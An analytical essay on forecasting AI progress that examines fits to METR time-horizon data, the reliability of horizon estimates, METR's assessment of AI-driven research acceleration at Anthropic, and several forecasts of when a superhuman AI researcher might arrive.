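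Whether a curve's errors are scored in minutes or in logarithms matters because the horizons range from seconds to hours. A sigmoid with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 200 minutes, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds in March 2023. METR had measured 5.4 minutes, about fifty times as long. In minutes, that error counts for no more than a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but in logarithms it would be very large. The sigmoid's error in minutes is low because it fits the most recent systems closely, and the earlier systems, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth, barely affect the score.

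METR says it did not use a logistic curve because it had seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. Sigmoids fitted to a rising curve also tend to place the inflection near the date of the forecast, as they did for epidemics. These are reasons to distrust the method in general, but the sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues makes a prediction specific enough to check, and they say that more data should decide which curve forecasts better.

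### Where the sigmoid puts the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The preprint does not state the ceiling, but it can be estimated from two systems released on either side of the inflection on 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. If the fitted curve passes close to both, its value at the inflection is about 100 minutes and its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

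The reported error also limits how high the curve can be. With 15 systems and a mean squared error of 27, the squared errors add up to about 410, so the curve can't be off by more than about 20 minutes for any system. It was therefore no higher than 129 minutes in July 2025 and lower still in June, so twice its June value is at most about 260 minutes.

| Horizon | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, from o3 and Grok 4 | 188–218 |
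| Highest ceiling consistent with the reported error | about 260 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 tasks | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, bottom of the confidence interval | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, central estimate | 719 |

Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling even on the original tasks. METR published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the preprint, but Ge and colleagues' data stop with the previous system. That result alone would be weak evidence against the ceiling, since the interval for Opus 4.5 started at 110 minutes. The result for Opus 4.6 is clearer evidence. METR's estimate, published eleven days after the preprint's date, was more than three times the likely ceiling.

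The January revision complicates the comparison, because the sigmoid describes horizons on the original tasks and the Opus 4.6 estimate uses the new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions, the largest increase METR reported. Raising the highest possible ceiling by 55% gives about 400 minutes, still far below the Opus 4.6 estimate of 719. The bottom of that estimate's confidence interval is below the raised ceiling, so the Opus 4.6 result alone could be a fluke. But growth continued in the November update, when a curve that had passed its inflection in June 2025 should have been almost flat.

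### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues put more emphasis on a second model, which gives a reason for progress to slow. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two technologies. The first is the base system, which developers improve with more data, larger networks and better training. The second is reasoning, meaning additional training to work through a problem step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024:

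h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂r)

Here b and r are sigmoids for base ability and reasoning, each rising from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Systems without reasoning have r = 0. In the fit, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability began to level off just as reasoning arrived, and the gains from reasoning hid the slowdown. The explanation resembles Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, except that the two technologies multiply each other instead of one replacing the other, and Ge and colleagues don't assume that another will follow.

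They support the idea with a theorem about k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. Before the first technology flattens, f grows exponentially, like e^(kx). After the last one passes its inflection, f always stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is roughly:

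f(x) ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Ge and colleagues describe this middle period as exponential progress whose base decays. On a logarithmic scale, it bends visibly downward. With k technologies, each contributes equally to the growth rate until it flattens, so the rate falls by 1/k of its original value each time one flattens. With two technologies, the doubling time doubles when the first one flattens. METR's doubling times shortened instead. The fitted model can accommodate this by letting reasoning improve faster than base ability did, but the theorem doesn't explain this acceleration because it assumes that all the technologies improve at the same speed.

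The two-part model needs a separate test, because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. In the model, reasoning was at half its maximum on 6 June 2026, so further gains in reasoning could at most double the horizon. Base ability was already past its own halfway point, so further gains there would less than double it. The ceiling is therefore less than four times the June value. If the horizon started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about six hours by June, which puts the ceiling below 24 hours. If base ability had almost stopped improving by then, the ceiling would be nearer 12 hours.

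Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, about twice the value on either curve for June. The two-part model and METR's original trend were therefore both too low before they were due to diverge. If the horizon had then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been nearly 70 hours when METR published its update on 20 November, about three times the model's highest possible ceiling. That figure is an extrapolation across two sets of tasks, and the curves had been due to diverge less than five months earlier. Still, leveling off should have begun to show by then, and METR found no such slowdown on tasks that a program can score.

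This is strong evidence against the fitted dates but weaker evidence against the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A defender of the model can therefore add a third technology and move the last inflection to a later year. Predicting when growth will end requires a way to tell that no new technology is coming, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

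### How much depends on the tasks

All of these comparisons rely on METR's horizon estimates, which are rough for recent systems. In March 2026 METR examined how much the estimates depend on its own choices and found that the largest uncertainty came from the selection of tasks, which often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The suite then had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained the system on any of the public tasks.

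Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to a model's successes and failures. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons.

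The human times are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might cut the best systems' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

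Applying the private-task, curve-shape and noise corrections together would lower Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 200 minutes, close to the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' sigmoid. But this requires taking the maximum or central value of every correction and assuming that none overlap. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave results within its existing confidence intervals.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that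 grows with task length would affect it. For example, if METR tends to give harder tasks to more skilled people, it will underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to different tasks and found a similar contrast. Its main results used task lengths estimated by AI systems. When the author calibrated those lengths against personal estimates for three tasks, the horizons were three to eight times lower. This brought them close to METR's, though the author thought the match was probably a coincidence. The doubling time in that version was 5.7 months, somewhat shorter than METR's original seven. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, at very different absolute levels.

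A steady doubling time doesn't establish that ability is growing steadily. METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

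GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025, so some of the fast growth in between came from crossing the easier range of task lengths. The horizon kept growing at least as fast in 2025, although growth might have been expected to slow as the best systems reached the harder range.

### When a horizon becomes infinite

Measuring ability by task length can also make ordinary progress look like a singularity. Suppose an AI has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69 divided by its hourly error rate. If developers start with an error rate of 10% an hour and cut it by one percentage point a month, the horizon is seven hours at the start, 14 after five months and 69 after nine. After ten months the error rate is zero and the horizon is infinite. The horizon grows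 hyperbolically to a finite-time singularity, though the AI has only stopped making a certain kind of mistake.

Ord argues that an infinite time horizon on METR's measure may mean only perfect reliability on a narrow set of tasks. A system that reliable would be very useful, but it might still be unable to choose a research question or tell whether an evaluation is worth running. A hyperbola fitted to time horizons therefore can't be used to date an intelligence explosion the way one fitted to research output might be.

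People also fail more often as tasks get longer. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success rate of 50% or 80% is too strict for very long tasks, and that AI should be compared with the human success rate at each length. An AI would then have an unlimited horizon once it was as reliable as people on tasks of every length. The essay estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027. METR has given little weight to its data on human reliability because it offered participants poor incentives to finish long tasks. If many of them gave up early, the comparison understates human ability and makes the forecast date too early.

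Forecasters find it hard to say which horizon corresponds to the threshold. The AI Futures Project used METR's trend to predict when AI would automate programming so fully that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up the AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they do not know what horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagree with others about how sharply the trend should bend upward, which can change the predicted date enormously. Forecasters who measure capability thus still have to estimate a threshold, and this is about as hard as estimating the brain's computing power. They have begun to supplement the horizon with other evidence, such as AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

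### Tasks inside the companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on these tasks with data on how AI performs in real research at OpenAI and Google. He used the 80% horizon. METR had not measured the systems in question, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

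| Forecast of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon estimated from ECI, same AI system | 33 times too long | 41 times too long |
| METR horizon estimated from ECI, best system on 1 September 2026 | 133 times too long | 177 times too long |
| AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project | 111 times too long | 114 times too long |

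The second row starts from an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the two ratios gives 80% horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports the same kind of gap between METR's tasks and work that OpenAI's employees assign. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished AI systems. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), had announced in September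 an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both results can be true, because a system that completes some tasks of several days may still fail at many shorter ones.

Naam's critics raised three objections. One was that ECI might not be the right measure. All the METR horizons in his table are converted from ECI scores, and by September they were well beyond the 16 hours that METR's old tasks could reliably measure. An error in the conversion would change every ratio based on it, but only a very large error would remove a 33-fold gap.

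Another possibility was that Anthropic was far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why a forecast for the best system in the world exceeds what researchers at those two companies see, but it doesn't explain the first row, which compares estimates for the same system. It is also hard to check because Anthropic has published less detailed data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

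The third objection, about impossible tasks, is stronger than it may seem. Employees sometimes assign work that nobody could complete as described, because a file is missing or the idea behind it is wrong. A system might have a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80% when all its tasks are possible. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. By METR's formula, its 80% horizon then falls to five minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about six hours. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon at all.

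A modest share of impossible tasks could thus account for much of Naam's gap without making AI any less capable. OpenAI's figure of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours on internal work, about 10 to 15 times its 80% horizon. The gap at 50% success is therefore a better guide to ability. It still appears considerable, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks in February, months before OpenAI's agents were doing their internal work.

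A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the shape of the curve. If internal horizons were 33 times shorter than METR's but doubled equally fast, they would lag by about five doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months each. Slower growth would matter far more, because the lag would keep increasing. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company. Employees also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which could make growth look slower. OpenAI's September report describes researchers handing over increasingly complex tasks and agents succeeding at them more often.

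## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

The length of tasks AI completes shows what it could contribute to research, but an intelligence explosion depends on how much each AI system speeds up the development of the next. Most of the evidence on this is inside AI companies. In autumn 2026, METR examined the evidence at Anthropic, and within days the AI Futures Project used the result to forecast that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027.

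### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for models Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try those models itself and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

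The main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR combined this with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

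The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

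Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. Readers can't see the estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

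Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold acceleration caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

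### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR gave these polls little weight, but the answers are consistent with a twofold overall speed-up. Suppose a project needs five days of a researcher's work and five days of running experiments on the available chips. If AI makes the researcher ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days instead of ten, which is only 1.8 times as fast. However fast the researcher becomes, the experiments still take five days, so the project can't go more than twice as fast.

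In practice a faster researcher can design smaller experiments or choose better ones, so the limit is less rigid. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter about equally:

research speed = √(labor × computing)

With computing fixed, labor must become four times as productive to double the speed of research. Overall progress speeds up less than research does, because AI models also improve when companies train them with more computing power, and faster research doesn't speed up that part. The table assumes that better algorithms and larger training runs normally each supply half of all progress.

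| Productivity of researchers | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires a four- to ninefold gain in labor, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. The required gain rises over time because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI must contribute increasingly more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the gain needed today at perhaps tenfold. This is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence because both numbers are rough.

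Other evidence from earlier in 2026 suggests smaller gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate the gain in productivity, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their productivity rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.83. This result barely changes with how well code and other work substitute for each other. It falls to about two if AI uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, which is possible, and further if much of the new code has little value. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5.

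A 2.5-fold gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress about 1.3-fold under the table's formula. Kwa uses a slightly different formula for research speed, labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, and does not separate out larger training runs. Under that formula, a 3.5-fold gain in labor is enough to double the speed of research. The same staff productivity can therefore support quite different claims about the feedback, depending on what an analyst includes in "progress".

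Asking people how much AI helps them has its own problems. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In a controlled trial in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August but later judged the results unreliable, because more and more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Those who declined had probably gained the most from it (METR, 2026).

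### Six routes to a date

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They used this estimate to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

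| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | recent progress in AI's research skill, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | self-reported productivity gains, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | the rising gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
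| Davidson's toy model | software feedback, assuming that it runs away | sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means judgment about which experiments are worth running. The linear extension assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at the recent pace and that automation adds no further acceleration. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's other parameters.

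The second method extends staff's self-reported productivity gains exponentially until they reach the level expected of a superhuman researcher. Lifland and colleagues consider an exponential too cautious in some ways, but recognize that people may exaggerate their gains.

Anthropic has published a graph of how many of its research tasks AI does with little or no human help. Extending the trend gives a date of late 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reads the same data as implying that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. This method assumes that AI takes over the last tasks as quickly as the earlier ones. If people keep doing the hardest tenth of the tasks, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up.

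The fourth method uses the apparent increase in how much each point on the index adds to research speed. Its later date is based on the self-reported gains of the past year. Its earlier date is based on the assumption that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, which makes the recent rise steeper. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software feedback alone can keep accelerating progress, so a superhuman researcher would have to arrive before then.

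The last method uses the project's full model, which includes the effect of automation on the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and took the median date from those. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

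### What a 4% surprise implies

Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts from the same model. Even in the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the forecasting model was wrong. About six weeks before Mowshowitz's article, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5, so the forecasting model was probably wrong to some extent.

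AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast fully automated coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it expected smaller speed-ups from partial automation. That expectation is the likely error, since METR's estimate suggests that these speed-ups are larger than the revised model allowed.

This makes the filtered date of February 2027 doubtful. The model assumes that partial automation helps little, so it produces a 1.7-fold speed-up mainly in histories where AI is already close to full automation. In the median history that passed the filter, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median human researcher. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of this. If partial automation helps more than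 the model assumed, the same speed-up is compatible with a later date. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish the cause of the error, and the filter works only if the model is right about the histories that pass it.

The project's assessments also moved in both directions within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November they estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities, but forecasters who relied on different ones would have revised the date in opposite directions.

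### How sensitive the date is

The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on about a year of data from Anthropic. A simple calculation shows how much depends on METR's central estimate. It starts with the gain in speed above normal, which was 0.2 in May if AI made progress 1.2 times as fast, and assumes that this gain keeps growing exponentially at the rate implied by the November figure. The three rows apply METR's 80% share to its low, central and high estimates.

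| METR's total speed-up | AI's part in November | Doubling time of the gain | Time until progress is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 30 months | 13 years |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | 1 year |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 months | 6 months |

None of these totals would have surprised METR. The same method applied to these totals gives an intelligence explosion in mid-2027 or none before the late 2030s. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

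The estimated acceleration in index scores also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later progress look faster.

A year is also short enough that one new product can shape the trend. Scores for Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos, a more capable family of models, arrived in spring 2026. Mowshowitz reports that adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a jump alone much less plausible. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the points and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If so, part of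 the twofold pace came from the jump and will not recur.

The index also has no natural unit. Distances on it depend on how much harder one test is than another, which the analyst has to assume. If the analyst spaces the hardest tests twice as far apart, models that are now passing them appear to improve twice as fast. METR found that different assumptions about the spread of difficulty put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out this source of error. Fithian found the same problem with the length of tasks.

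Extra compute could also explain some of the speed-up. METR's confident finding was about the growth of training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Kwa's formula implies that doubling experiment compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast without any help from AI. The old trend would already reflect steady growth in experiment compute, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped test this explanation, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

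### Bottlenecks in the laboratory and in society

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) have a different reason for doubting that faster AI research will quickly transform the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of social change more than capabilities will. For example, AI may find drugs faster, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and his coauthors want institutions to look for ways to shorten such delays.

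The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe have little bearing on the 2027 date. Lifland and colleagues forecast an event inside a single company, which doesn't need hospitals or regulators to change before it can hand its own research over to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR looked for bottlenecks there and found no obvious one that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. The delays would matter more for the forecast that AI will soon automate all white-collar work, if "automate" means that employers have adopted it.

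Their other argument, which applies directly to the laboratory, is that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify from its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A superhuman researcher would have to do this kind of work. Lifland and colleagues do allow for it, since their simplest method extrapolates research taste, but METR's figures come from well-specified tasks. If taste improves more slowly than test scores, the forecast date moves later.

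### Signs of an S-curve

The rate of progress can double on an S-curve. On a logistic curve, yearly gains double as the level rises from 10% to about 24% of the ceiling, and they keep growing until the halfway point. The acceleration would be real, but it would end even if AI's contribution to research stayed the same.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, popst suggests that companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which gives a burst of progress that can't last. If reinforcement learning, for example, takes 10% of a company's training compute and its share grows 2.5-fold a year, it will use the whole budget in two and a half years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. popst also notes that the index began rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools were of much use to researchers. Epoch AI linked that earlier acceleration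 to reasoning models, which started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January revision, used the same argument to forecast that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep growing tenfold a year only until reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing, in 2026 or 2027. Growth was still tenfold a year in November 2026, but the forecast could prove right if growth slows by the end of 2027.

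Several observations over the next year or two would help to distinguish the two cases.

| Observation | Lasting acceleration | Steep part of an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| AECI points gained per year | stay at about twice the old rate, or rise | fall back towards the old rate |
| Progress once reinforcement learning has a large share of computing | keeps its pace | slows |
| Computing needed to match last year's best model | falls faster each year | falls at the old rate or more slowly |
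| Other developers | speed up as their own AI improves | stay near 1.4 or drop |
| Papers by AI agents | begin to pass expert review | fail while scores on verifiable tasks rise |

The third row would be the most informative, because it measures algorithmic progress in units of computing, which don't depend on the spacing of test questions. An analyst would have to divide that progress by the computing used in experiments to see whether research had become more productive. Anthropic has estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are redacted.

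The first row needs care, because a rate that doubles once and then stays constant gives a steeper straight line, not an explosion. By Cotra's reasoning, though, even that constant rate would mean AI was contributing more each year.

Revenue is independent of benchmarks, but total revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total was enough to push the combined growth rate towards tenfold.
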